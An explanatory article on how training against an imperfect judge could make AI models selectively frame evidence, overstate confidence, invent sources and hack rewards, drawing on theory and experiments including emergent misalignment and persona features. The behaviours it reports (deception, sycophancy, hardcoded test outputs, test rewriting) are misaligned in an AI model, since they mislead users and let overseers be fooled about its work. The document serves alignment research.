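# How small exploits of a judge's errors may grow into broad dishonesty during AI training

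## Training on a judge's approval and the claim of drift

Companies train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in stages. In the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Later stages turn it into an assistant. In several of these, a judge scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Every kind of judge makes mistakes, whether it is a person, a second model that imitates people's ratings, another language model with a list of criteria, or a set of automatic tests.

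A judge exploit is a feature of an answer that raises its score without making the answer better or truer. The drift hypothesis is that small exploits, such as leaving out inconvenient evidence or sounding surer than the evidence allows, can grow into systematic deception if training rewards them. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this in which a model that learns a shortcut on one task can develop a habit of pursuing whatever the evaluator rewards on other tasks too, and in some cases comes to deceive the people who oversee it.

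### How a judge's scores change a model

The best-known method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI established the usual three-step procedure in 2022 with its InstructGPT model, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains each step.

The recipe starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect good example answers and train the model to imitate them word by word. Before this step, a model only continues text. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about executive orders, gambling law and plant breeders' rights. A model that had gone through the later stages answered in two sentences.

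Raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a separate model, the reward model, to predict these picks by giving each answer a single score. In the standard version, called the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two scores determines the predicted chance that a rater prefers one answer to the other. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a one-point lead means about 73%. The calculation has no term for whether an answer is true, so if raters tend to pick longer or more assured answers, the model learns to give higher scores for length and assurance.

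The last step updates the policy, which is the model seen as a probability distribution over possible outputs. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make the higher-scoring answers more probable. The cycle then repeats with new prompts. Because the model finds high-scoring answers at this step by producing them, not by being shown examples, it can learn a trick that no human demonstrated.

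Developers know that the reward model has flaws, and most of them add a brake. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the reason in a sentence: a policy that maximizes the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. The brake is the KL penalty (after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler), a charge for moving the policy's output probabilities away from those of the starting model. For a single answer the charge comes to roughly

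β × log(probability now ÷ probability at the start),

where β is a number that the developers choose. An answer that rises from a 1% chance to a 50% chance costs about 3.9β, whatever it says. The trade-off between score and penalty has an exact solution, which fixes how far a given scoring error can move the policy. Wang and colleagues point to a weakness in the brake itself. It measures how much the policy has changed and is blind to the direction, so a policy can take on a flattering tone at very little cost.

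### Three measures of one answer

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three quantities that are easily confused. True quality is what the developers want, such as a correct answer. Establishing it usually takes several experts with no time limit, which is too expensive to do at scale. The human rating is one ordinary rater's judgment, often made in a hurry. The training score is the number that the reward model returns. Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". Of the three quantities, the policy update uses only the training score.

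The distance between what developers want and what they reward therefore has two sources, which add up:

true quality − training score = (true quality − human rating) + (human rating − training score).

One bracket contains the human rater's mistakes, and the other contains the reward model's mistakes in predicting the rater. An exploit that works only on the reward model can look absurd. Lambert mentions policies that repeat rare words because a quirk of the reward model gives points for them, and anyone who reads such an answer will reject it. Exploits of the rater are harder to notice. The reward model has learned the rater's weakness, so an answer that exploits it scores well in training and can also persuade the people who inspect the finished model. Wen and colleagues later tested this possibility with human evaluators under time limits. The drift hypothesis is mainly about exploits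 of the rater.

Early in training the gap may hardly matter, because the policy's answers still resemble those the reward model was trained on, and for such answers a high score usually goes with quality. Strong optimization then pushes the policy towards kinds of answers that the raters seldom saw. Wang and colleagues write that the score for these answers depends mostly on superficial signs of quality. The score can keep rising after quality has peaked and begun to fall.

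Using a different kind of judge changes the errors that training can exploit but doesn't remove them. When a language model does the judging, the policy learns to get that model's approval, which can mean exploiting its particular blind spots. Automatic tests are less open to flattery, but they typically check only the final result, so an answer with made-up reasoning can score as well as one with valid reasoning.

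### Five answers to one question

Suppose a user asks a model whether a certain herbal remedy shortens colds, and that six trials have tested it. Two small trials found that colds ended about a day sooner, and the other four, including the largest, found no difference. The model's training data covers all six. It could write any of the following answers.

| Kind of answer | What the model writes | What a judge must do to catch it |
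|---|---|---|
| Honest | Two small trials found colds about a day shorter. Four others, including the largest, found no effect. It probably does little. | Nothing to catch |
| Selective framing | Two trials found that people who took it recovered about a day sooner. | Know about the other four trials |
| Overstated confidence | Yes, it shortens colds by about a day. | Know how weak the evidence is |
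| Unverified claim | Yes, by about a day, because it stops the virus from multiplying in the throat. | Look for evidence of the mechanism |
| Invented source | Yes, by about a day. A trial of 1,200 patients at a leading university hospital confirmed it. | Search for the trial |

The selectively framed answer is literally true but misleading. This kind of deception is called paltering, and it is the mildest of the four faults.

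A hurried judge may well prefer the answers in the lower rows. Drawing on earlier studies, Wen and colleagues report that overloaded raters use shortcuts, overlook subtle errors, and approve flawed answers that are assertive, long or sycophantic (flattering or agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy). The honest answer looks like hedging to such a rater. Selective framing removes that impression, overstated confidence makes the answer more assertive, and the claim about the virus makes it longer and seemingly more expert. The invented trial might score highest of all, since a citation looks like support and a rater with three minutes per answer may not check it, but this is only a plausible inference.

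But a more serious fault is not necessarily harder to catch. Anyone can search for the invented trial and find nothing within minutes, whereas exposing the selective answer requires knowing which studies it leaves out. If a judge looked up every citation, the invented source would score worst and the selective answer might score best. How far down the table training pushes a model therefore depends on which checks the judge makes.

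### Dishonesty and error

Whether a false answer is dishonest depends on what the model believes. If the model had learned from a bad summary of the research that the remedy works, its confident yes would be mistaken but not dishonest. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines an answer as truthful if it is true, and as honest if it reports the value that the model considers most probable.

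This presupposes that a model has something like beliefs. *Truthful AI* (2021), an early treatment of the subject, proposed ascribing to a system the beliefs that predict its behaviour where it acts competently and that correspond naturally to the computations behind that behaviour. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) used a more practical test. It gave a model a task that created pressure to state a falsehood, such as drafting a press statement, then asked about the same fact several times in a neutral way. If the neutral answers were consistent, they counted as the model's belief, and contradicting that belief under pressure counted as a lie. None of the leading models in the main comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, those with more training compute tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and less honest (−0.60).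 Those models are now old, but the result shows why a test of factual accuracy cannot also serve as a test of honesty.

Both definitions are too narrow for the study of drift. Ren and colleagues count explicit falsehoods and leave out omissions. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026), which treats dishonesty as a kind of software defect, also excludes omissions, along with implied claims and differences in confidence. Neither definition would count paltering as dishonest, yet drift is supposed to begin with paltering. The hypothesis requires a wider definition, under which an output is dishonest when what it asserts, what it leads an ordinary reader to conclude, or the confidence it expresses departs from what the model internally represents as true. By this standard, all four faulty answers in the table are dishonest if the model represents the evidence as mixed. The claim about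 the virus is dishonest even if the model has no view on the mechanism, because the answer presents the claim as settled when the model does not represent it that way.

The wider definition is harder to apply. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that honesty has no operational definition when researchers cannot tell what a model assesses to be true. Researchers who study training face another problem. If months of rewarded overstatement also changed the model's replies to neutral questions, a test like that of Ren and colleagues would record errors where it had previously recorded lies, and the model would seem to have become honest but misinformed.

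### What drift would look like

The drift hypothesis contains three claims, and evidence for one of them need not support the others.

Intensification means that the same exploit becomes more frequent on the same tasks. Researchers can test for it by asking successive checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) the same set of questions and counting the selectively framed answers. A rising share is evidence of intensification, provided neutral questions show that the model still represents the omitted trials as real, while a flat or falling share is evidence against it. Few people would dispute this part of the drift claim, since the policy update is designed to make high-scoring answers more common.

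Widening is dishonesty on tasks where dishonesty was never rewarded. Suppose a hurried judge scores a model's answers about health, while reliable tests score its programming. Dishonesty has widened if the model begins to misreport which programs it has run, and does so more often than an otherwise identical model given the same amount of training under a careful judge. A difference only on health questions would not count as widening. The comparison is needed because long training can change a model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to the exploit.

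Escalation is a change to more serious kinds of dishonesty, such as from slanted framing to fabrication. Surveys often rank such behaviour by seriousness. The "Deception Ladder" in *AI Deception* (2025) runs from simple responses to the training data up to strategic deception, and Wang and colleagues distinguish four levels: exploiting surface features such as length, fabricating reasoning, manipulating the judge, and tampering with the tests. These rankings don't show that any particular model moves from one level to the next. Testing for that requires rewarding only the mild exploit and measuring whether the serious one becomes more common. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, for example, training GPT-4.1 on low-harm exploits raised its rate of high-harm ones from 28% to 78%. If slanted framing became routine while fabrication stayed at its starting rate,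 that would count against escalation. And if the judge rewards invented sources directly, their appearance shows only that the model learned what it was rewarded for. A real training run may still reach fabrication through a series of such rewarded steps, but then better checking of citations should stop it, and we wouldn't need to suppose that slanted framing had changed the model more generally.

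The rival expectation is that exploits stay narrow and stop where the judge catches them. Earlier findings give this some support. *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks*, an early experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo, acknowledges that previously observed reward hacking (getting high scores through flaws in the scoring instead of by doing the task as intended) was confined to the specific flaws that training had exposed. More recently, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, trained two open-weight models on coding tasks with exploitable scoring and concluded that the models had learned a set of tricks. They argue that a general drive for reward should have produced fairly even gains wherever a score could be gamed, but their models gained mostly in situations close to training and did poorly in others. How far hacking spreads may also depend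 on the model family. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, a study with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, GPT-OSS models carried hacking over to new exploits after fine-tuning, while Qwen models did so only when explicitly asked to hack.

Friedl and colleagues prove a theorem that partly fits both expectations. If the judge makes mistakes during training that follow a pattern a model can learn, then any agent that achieves the best possible score under every change of circumstances will report what the judge would believe instead of what it believes itself. They also prove that this can still occur when the judge makes no mistakes during training, as long as the judge would make them elsewhere. The proofs concern an ideal agent and do not show that real training produces one, let alone by small steps. Such an agent would mislead people on questions it had never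 met in training, which looks like widening, but it would tell the truth wherever the judge would catch a lie, as the rival view expects. An experiment can therefore distinguish the two expectations only if it includes questions on which the judge would catch a lie.

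## How optimisation enlarges a small judging error

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), a paper that proposed a simpler alternative to RLHF, derives the exact solution to the trade-off between score and KL penalty. For a prompt x, the best policy gives an answer y the probability

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) ÷ β) ÷ Z(x).

Here π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives this answer, r(x, y) is the judge's score for it, and β is the strength of the KL penalty. The exponential function, exp, turns the score into a multiplier. A score of zero leaves an answer's weight unchanged, and every additional β points multiply the weight by about 2.7. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of all the weights, makes the probabilities add up to one. The smaller β is, the further the scores can move the policy from the starting model.

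The derivation in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) compares answers by their net score, which is an answer's score minus the KL penalty for making that answer more common. If one answer had a higher net score than another, the policy could gain by shifting probability towards it, which would raise its penalty. At the best policy no such gain remains, so every answer has the same net score. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a rule for updating beliefs, with the starting model as the prior and the scores as the evidence. A judge's mistake is then like false evidence, and a smaller β gives it more weight.

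*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the score into a true part and a spurious part. Since the exponential of a sum is a product, the spurious part separately multiplies an answer's weight by exp(error ÷ β). If the judge overrates an answer by half a point, the answer's weight grows by a factor of 1.6 at β = 1 and 148 at β = 0.1.

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers a question honestly 90% of the time, overclaims 9% of the time and fabricates evidence 1% of the time. The judge favours confident answers, so it scores honest answers 0, overclaiming ones 0.5 and fabricated ones 0.8. At β = 1 the weights are 0.9 × 1, 0.09 × 1.65 and 0.01 × 2.23. Dividing each by their total, 1.07, gives shares of about 84%, 14% and 2%. The table shows the rounded percentages of honest, overclaiming and fabricated answers for smaller values of β. The last column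 shows the results if the judge is better at spotting fabrication and scores it only 0.3.

| β | Fabrication scores 0.8 | Fabrication scores 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 90 / 9 / 1 | 90 / 9 / 1 |
| 1 | 84 / 14 / 2 | 85 / 14 / 1 |
| 0.25 | 50 / 37 / 14 | 56 / 42 / 2 |
| 0.16 | 20 / 46 / 33 | 30 / 68 / 2 |
| 0.1 | 2 / 30 / 68 | 6 / 92 / 1 |

In the middle column, overclaiming rises to a peak of about 46% and then fabrication overtakes it, although the judge's scores are the same in every row. Fabrication starts with one-ninth the weight of overclaiming, but its higher score multiplies its relative weight by exp(0.3 ÷ β). That factor is 1.35 at β = 1, reaches 9 at about β = 0.14, where the two are equal, and is 20 at β = 0.1.

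Each row is the endpoint of a different training run, because developers choose β and the formula describes where training would finish. But the rows can also serve as a rough picture of stages in a single run. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) compares training with natural selection: a kind of answer becomes more common while its score is above the policy's current average, and less common once it is below. In the simplest version of this model, the mixture after t units of training follows the same formula with t in place of 1/β. Overclaiming becomes more common as long as the average score is under 0.5, and less common once enough fabrications have pushed the average above that.

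In the last column, the better judge prevents escalation beyond overclaiming. But at β = 0.1 the share of honest answers rises only from 2% to 6%, while overclaiming accounts for 92%. To keep the model honest, the judge would also have to stop rating overclaiming above honesty.

### Where a judge must be accurate

A judge's average accuracy on the starting model's answers is a poor guide to these effects. In the example, fabrication determines the outcome under strong optimisation, but it contributes only 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 points to the judge's average error on those answers, less than a fifth of what overclaiming contributes. An auditor who sampled those answers would find one fabrication in a hundred and might reasonably worry about something else.

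Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of the point in *Chasing the Tail*. They assume that the true quality of the starting model's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the judge's scores have the same spread but may go to the wrong answers. The final policy's quality is then the average true quality of those answers, with an answer scored u given weight exp(u ÷ β). At β = 0.1, the top-scored tenth of answers carries about 63% of the weight. A judge that misjudges the best answers can therefore look acceptable under weak optimisation and fail badly under strong optimisation. One that ranks the best tenth correctly but misjudges all the others still comes close to the ideal result at moderate strength.

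The starting model rarely produces very good answers, so developers have few examples of them for training the judge. Zhang and colleagues took examples from stronger models and used them to refine written grading criteria. On health questions, refining the criteria on several varied pairs of very good answers raised the trained model's win rate against a stronger reference model from 22% with the initial criteria to 34%.

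Frequent mistakes do much less harm if they are random. In the model of Rad and colleagues, the outcome depends on the rate at which the judge passes good answers minus the rate at which it passes bad ones. If the difference is positive, bad answers eventually die out and noise only delays this, but if it is negative, they take over. In training runs on Python problems with artificially corrupted scores, the outcome switched at zero, as predicted. But the model assumes that all bad answers are equally likely to fool the judge. A judge that passes 80% of good answers and 30% of bad ones looks safe by this measure, yet if it passes 95% of answers with one rare fault, that fault will spread.

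The size of the largest errors matters too. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if extreme overratings are very rare (a light-tailed error), loosening the KL penalty can keep improving true quality. If they are more common (a heavy-tailed error), a policy can reach any score while being no better than the starting model. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, which is mildly reassuring. However, the worked example has no extreme scores and still ends badly, because its errors consistently favour the worse answers.

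### When training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used the formula to find out when training makes a model more sycophantic. They studied prompts in which the user states or implies a false belief, and divided the possible answers into those that endorse the belief and those that correct it. (In their notation β is the inverse of the penalty's weight, so a larger β means stronger optimization.)

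Their first theorem covers any behaviour. The change in how often it occurs equals the covariance, across the starting model's answers, between the behaviour and the weight exp(r ÷ β), divided by the average weight Z. The proof takes a few lines. By the formula, the new frequency is the average of behaviour times weight, divided by the average weight. Subtracting the old frequency and putting both terms over Z leaves a covariance in the numerator. For a behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't, the result is

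change = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) ÷ Z,

where p is the starting share of agreeing answers and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers. Agreement therefore grows exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. The worked example obeys the same equation. If overclaiming and fabrication count as one behaviour, then at β = 1 the values are p = 0.1, m₁ = 1.71, m₀ = 1 and Z = 1.07, and the behaviour gains 6 percentage points.

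The factor p × (1 − p) is close to zero for a model that nearly always corrects the user. Shapira and colleagues conclude that such a model is practically immune, which is true while the weights are moderate. Under strong optimization, the gap between the weights can become large enough to offset the small factor, which is how fabrication rose from 1% to 68% in the table.

When optimisation is weak, agreement grows if agreeing answers have a higher average score than correcting ones. Stronger optimisation gives more weight to the highest scores, which can reverse this effect. If every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and the remaining 1% score 3, agreement rises at first but falls below its starting level once β drops below about 0.445, because of the few excellent corrections. Likewise, a judge that prefers corrections on average may still produce a sycophantic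 model if a few flattering answers get exceptional scores. A parallel theorem covers best-of-N selection, which draws N answers from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest score.

The preference for agreement comes from the raters. If the Bradley-Terry model describes them correctly, the reward model learns a gap in mean scores between agreeing and correcting answers that equals the average log-odds of raters preferring the agreeing answer, taken over all pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer. If the description is only approximate, the gap is still positive provided this average is large enough compared with the misfit. A simple majority for agreement isn't sufficient. If nine in ten agreeing answers win 60% of their comparisons and the tenth wins only 1%, agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but the tenth answer's lopsided losses pull the average log-odds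 slightly below zero, and the reward model learns to prefer corrections. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, since that person may share the misconception.

Shapira and colleagues propose penalising agreement with a false belief. Among all policies that agree no more often than the starting model did, they look for the one closest to the ordinary RLHF result. They prove that subtracting β × log(m₁ ÷ m₀) from the score of each agreeing answer, whenever that quantity is positive, produces this policy. The penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement during training, and they warn that selective framing makes agreement hard to detect and that a policy may learn to exploit the detector's errors.

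Such a penalty can also fail to restore the original mix of dishonest answers. Suppose developers in the worked example, at β = 0.1, apply it to dishonesty as a whole, with overclaiming and fabrication in one category. The penalty brings total dishonesty back to its initial 10%, but it reduces both kinds by the same factor, so fabrication remains more than twice as common as overclaiming. Fabrication ends at about 7% of all answers, seven times its initial share, even though a measure of overall dishonesty would show no change.

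To see how often real reward models prefer agreement, the researchers generated 128 answers to each of many factual prompts, half under instructions to support the user's mistaken view and half to correct it. Three public reward models scored the answers. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. As the theory predicts, increasing N in best-of-N selection made a separate model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the prompts where the reward model preferred corrections. A fully RLHF-trained version of that model was also more sycophantic than the version before RLHF.

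These tests are stronger evidence for the predicted direction of change than for the 30–40% figure. An instruction to be supportive may also have produced a warmer or more confident style, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. The reward models were small compared with deployed systems. On most of the prompts, the same optimisation would have made the model more truthful.

### Correcting one bias at a time

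If a judge has a known bias, developers can subtract its effect from the score. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Bias Substitution* with length bias, which many reward models have. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a public reward model and a penalty for each token (a word or piece of a word). They did four runs at each of three penalty strengths, one of which was zero.

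The penalty reduced average length as intended, from 204 tokens with no penalty to 170 with the strongest one. But the model's expressed confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to whether it was right. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, and sycophancy did not change significantly. The penalty caused the damage, since confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's level in the runs without it.

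A penalty on length discourages caveats because they take up space, and reward models tend to treat an answer without caveats as a confident one. The honest answer about the herbal remedy was also the longest of the five. In the formula, the penalty lowers some exponents, and the probability moves to whichever answers now score highest. Here, trying to remove a fairly harmless bias produced overstated confidence, one of the mild exploits from which drift is supposed to start. This result comes from one small model and one reward model, and the size of the effect may well differ elsewhere.

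Lamparth and colleagues also explain why developers could miss such a swap. Developers usually test a corrected judge on a fixed set of answers, but training moves the policy towards other answers. The paper proves that no score computed on the fixed set can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that moved the bias elsewhere or overcorrected it, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. The proof uses four cases that have the same judge, correction and test set and differ only in the starting model. All test scores are identical, but the trained policies turn out differently. Measuring the trained policies themselves, both for true quality and for biases that the correction did not target, does separate the cases. Of the 30 published correction methods they surveyed, none came with all of that evidence.

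### How training finds rare exploits

The formula describes the endpoint of training but not how training reaches it. It gives every answer with a nonzero starting probability its full share of the final probability, however rare the answer is at the start. Actual training can reinforce only the answers that the policy produces. At the extreme, in Rad and colleagues' model, a kind of answer with zero starting probability can never become more likely.

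This is the basis of the exploration argument that training finds mild exploits first and these make rarer ones reachable. Mild exploits come first because the model samples them more often. If the model in the worked example writes 16 answers to a prompt, there is a 78% chance that at least one overclaims and a 15% chance that at least one contains a fabrication. If only one answer in 10,000 contained a fabrication, the chance of getting one even in 64 attempts would be below 1%.

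The second half depends on how the exploits are related. Perhaps a model invents sources only to support overclaims, and does so in one of every thousand answers that overclaim. When 9% of its answers overclaim, about one answer in 11,000 contains an invented source. When 90% overclaim, about one in 1,100 does, so the judge has ten times as many opportunities to reward an invented source.

In this model, fabrication could spread more slowly once the policy mostly overclaims. The average score is already high by then, so a fabrication beats it by 0.3 points, compared with 0.75 at the start. However, GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, largely removes this slowdown because it subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's spread. One better answer among 16 otherwise equal ones then gets the same boost whether it is ahead by 0.3 points or by 0.75. *What is the Alignment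 Objective of GRPO?* (2025) finds a related effect on the KL penalty, whose effective weight shrinks as the policy concentrates on a single output.

The best evidence on the search comes from *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), which recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with exploitable scoring. It defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploited the flaw. Drawing more answers per prompt could make hacking start earlier, as the argument predicts. In one of the paper's two settings, the judge accepted any program that passed a few visible examples. At first, most of the programs that passed only those examples were flawed attempts at a solution. Programs with the expected outputs written in were much rarer, but they eventually dominated.

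But the starting rate of hacking did not by itself determine the onset, and some policies that hacked more at the start took longer to reach it. The order of the problems also mattered a great deal. Training on easy problems first led to an earlier onset than many other orders, possibly because it grouped the hard problems late in training, when few correct answers competed with the exploits. When the researchers used a simulator to help choose the order, they delayed the onset by 97% on average. So the onset depends on how much reward honest answers can earn during training, as well as on how rare the exploit is.

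Results from other experiments differ on whether mild faults come first. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), programs that satisfied the flawed judge but only partly met the true standard became more common before overt hacking took over. This is the expected order, but it doesn't establish that the first stage made the second reachable. Testing that would require blocking the mild exploit and seeing whether this delayed the serious one. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), two small models first tried and failed to rewrite the tests, then went back to solving the problems honestly, and later returned to hacking with a method that worked. EleutherAI tried many variations of reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models in its own exploitable environment, but none of them elicited hacking.

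### What the theory assumes

The formula is exact only for an ideal learner that can represent any distribution over answers and trains until it can improve no further. Real training falls short of this ideal and often stops early. The formula also assumes a constant β, which GRPO does not quite provide.

The most important assumption is that the judge never changes. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a case that fits this assumption, in which a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies and the policy exploited this until training collapsed. Developers can respond by collecting new ratings on the current policy's answers and retraining the reward model, although Zhang and colleagues call this costly and slow. In the worked example, once two thirds of the answers contained fabrications, raters would see them constantly. If they learned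 to check for them, retraining would lower the fabrication score, and the policy would return to overclaiming or to honesty.

Retraining helps only with faults that raters can recognise, so it may remove invented sources but leave selective framing in place. Wang and colleagues are more pessimistic, arguing that when judges and policies adapt to each other, their shared blind spots often become stable. Either way, a changing judge makes a steady progression from mild to serious faults less certain than the table suggests.

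Even with a fixed judge, the theory supports only part of the drift hypothesis. It directly explains intensification. It also explains escalation to a more serious fault when that fault earns a higher score, the starting model sometimes commits it, and optimisation is strong enough to overcome its rarity. This kind of escalation happens through rewarded steps, and better checking can stop it.

The formula cannot explain widening because it applies to each prompt separately. If the judge of programming answers is reliable, the ideal policy reports its test results honestly, whatever the judge of health answers has rewarded. Deng and colleagues found that rewarding an exploit on one problem made it more likely on others, but those problems shared the same flaw and training rewarded the exploit on all of them. The formula ignores the fact that real models use one set of parameters for every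 prompt, and an explanation of widening has to start with that fact.

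## Why a rewarded exploit might spread to other behaviour

A model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update that makes it more likely to overclaim on health questions will also change its answers about programming, at least slightly. These side effects aren't necessarily large, and they don't necessarily make the model less honest. The experiment that made researchers take the possibility of broader dishonesty seriously used supervised fine-tuning without a judge.

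### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security holes. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers included no warning. Afterwards the model misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that it praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice. This is called emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful or deceptive behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour.

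How often the model gave misaligned answers depended on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected and 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. When Betley and colleagues altered the prompts to look more like programming tasks, the rate on the eight questions rose to 65%.

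Two control models narrowed down the cause. One learned from secure answers to the same requests. The other learned from the same insecure answers, but the requests asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither became broadly misaligned in the original tests. This suggests that the misalignment came from what the insecure code implied about its writer when nobody had asked for it, rather than from the code alone.

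*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens when a model is rewarded for bad answers rather than trained to imitate them. The OpenAI team used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, with graders that rewarded insecure code or wrong advice on health, law or car maintenance. Broad misalignment appeared in many of these runs. A single score conveys much less information than a complete example answer, so the team inferred that broad misalignment must be easy for training to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. However, these graders were designed to reward wrong answers, which makes them much worse judges than a hurried rater who favours confident ones.

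### An aim of pleasing the grader

One explanation for why an exploit spreads is that the model learns to seek approval itself. If training covers thousands of tasks, with judges that have different blind spots, a model could learn a separate trick for each. But one general aim, to work out what the current judge will approve and then supply it, would work on all of them, and on new tasks where no learned trick applies. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, calls this a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple and needs no extra reasoning about further goals. Friedl and colleagues' theorem supports the idea for an ideal agent, which ends up reporting what the judge would believe.

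A model can have a habit of hacking without seeking reward in general. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gives the example of a model that always skips difficult tests but has no wider interest in reward. However, it also reports that two models trained to hack became more sensitive to beliefs about what graders want. Developers can't easily tell a hacking habit from general reward-seeking during training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a Redwood Research essay on how training selects motives, stresses that models that behave almost identically in training can behave radically differently after release. Another Redwood essay, *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, describes current misalignment as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly like a drive to do well in training and evaluations.

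This account explains bluffing well, since a bluff often earns approval. It fits Betley's result less well, because the model there was trained without a grader, and few graders would approve of praise for Nazis.

### An inference about character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters when it learns to predict text, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Further training then acts as evidence about who the Assistant is. When trained to write insecure code, the model can make such code more probable by shifting the Assistant towards the sort of character who would write it, which also changes how the Assistant behaves in other situations.

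Suppose a model gives 99% weight to an honest character and 1% to a deceiver, and the deceiver is 50 times as likely to plant a security hole. Under Bayes' rule, training on one example of a planted hole changes the odds of deceiver to honest character from 1:99 to 50:99, which raises the deceiver's weight to 34%. A second example raises it to 96%. If the user had asked for the security hole, both characters would have supplied it, and the odds would not have changed.

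Mild exploits are weaker evidence, but they can add up. If the deceiver is only twice as likely as the honest character to frame evidence selectively, ten examples bring its weight to 91%. Real training does not follow this rule exactly, and its examples are not independent evidence. But the calculation shows that this account supports the drift hypothesis only if dishonest characters commit the mild exploit noticeably more often than honest ones. If decent people in the training text frame evidence selectively just as often as liars do, rewarding it provides no evidence about character, however long training lasts.

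### A habit tied to the training context

A more modest explanation is that the model learns to misbehave when certain cues are present, and that the misbehaviour looks general only when the test prompts contain them. The jump from 20% to 65% in Betley's experiment was an early sign of this. Dubiński and colleagues found a much sharper contrast when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in the training data. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the eight plain questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 25% when the prompt began with an instruction to write the answer as a Python string.

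They also trained models on recipes that contained poison only if they contained fish. When poisonous recipes made up a fifth of the data, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. A developer who tested the model only with ordinary questions would have found nothing wrong.

However, the misbehaviour that the cue triggers is broad. When a coding template was present, the models gave harmful advice and endorsed extreme views on subjects unrelated to code, which a habit of writing insecure code should not include. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changes a model's tendencies both in general and in particular contexts, and that a model may learn a different persona for each context. The evidence for cues therefore shows more clearly when a model misbehaves than what it has learned.

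### Persona features

The OpenAI team looked for the cause in GPT-4o's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks that activity into components called features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Many features correspond to a recognisable theme. The team trained the autoencoder on activity from the middle layer while the model processed ordinary pre-training text, and obtained 2.1 million features.

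They then ran the model on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning on bad data, and picked the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most. To find out which of these affected behaviour, they steered the model by adding or subtracting a feature's direction in its internal activity while it wrote. They limited the strength of the steering so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent. Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly.

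The strongest feature, labelled "toxic persona", responds in ordinary text to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comic villain, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In the main experiments, its activity rose more in every misaligned model than in any aligned one, across all the kinds of data used. Several of the other features concern sarcasm. A further hint is that o3-mini models rewarded for wrong answers sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

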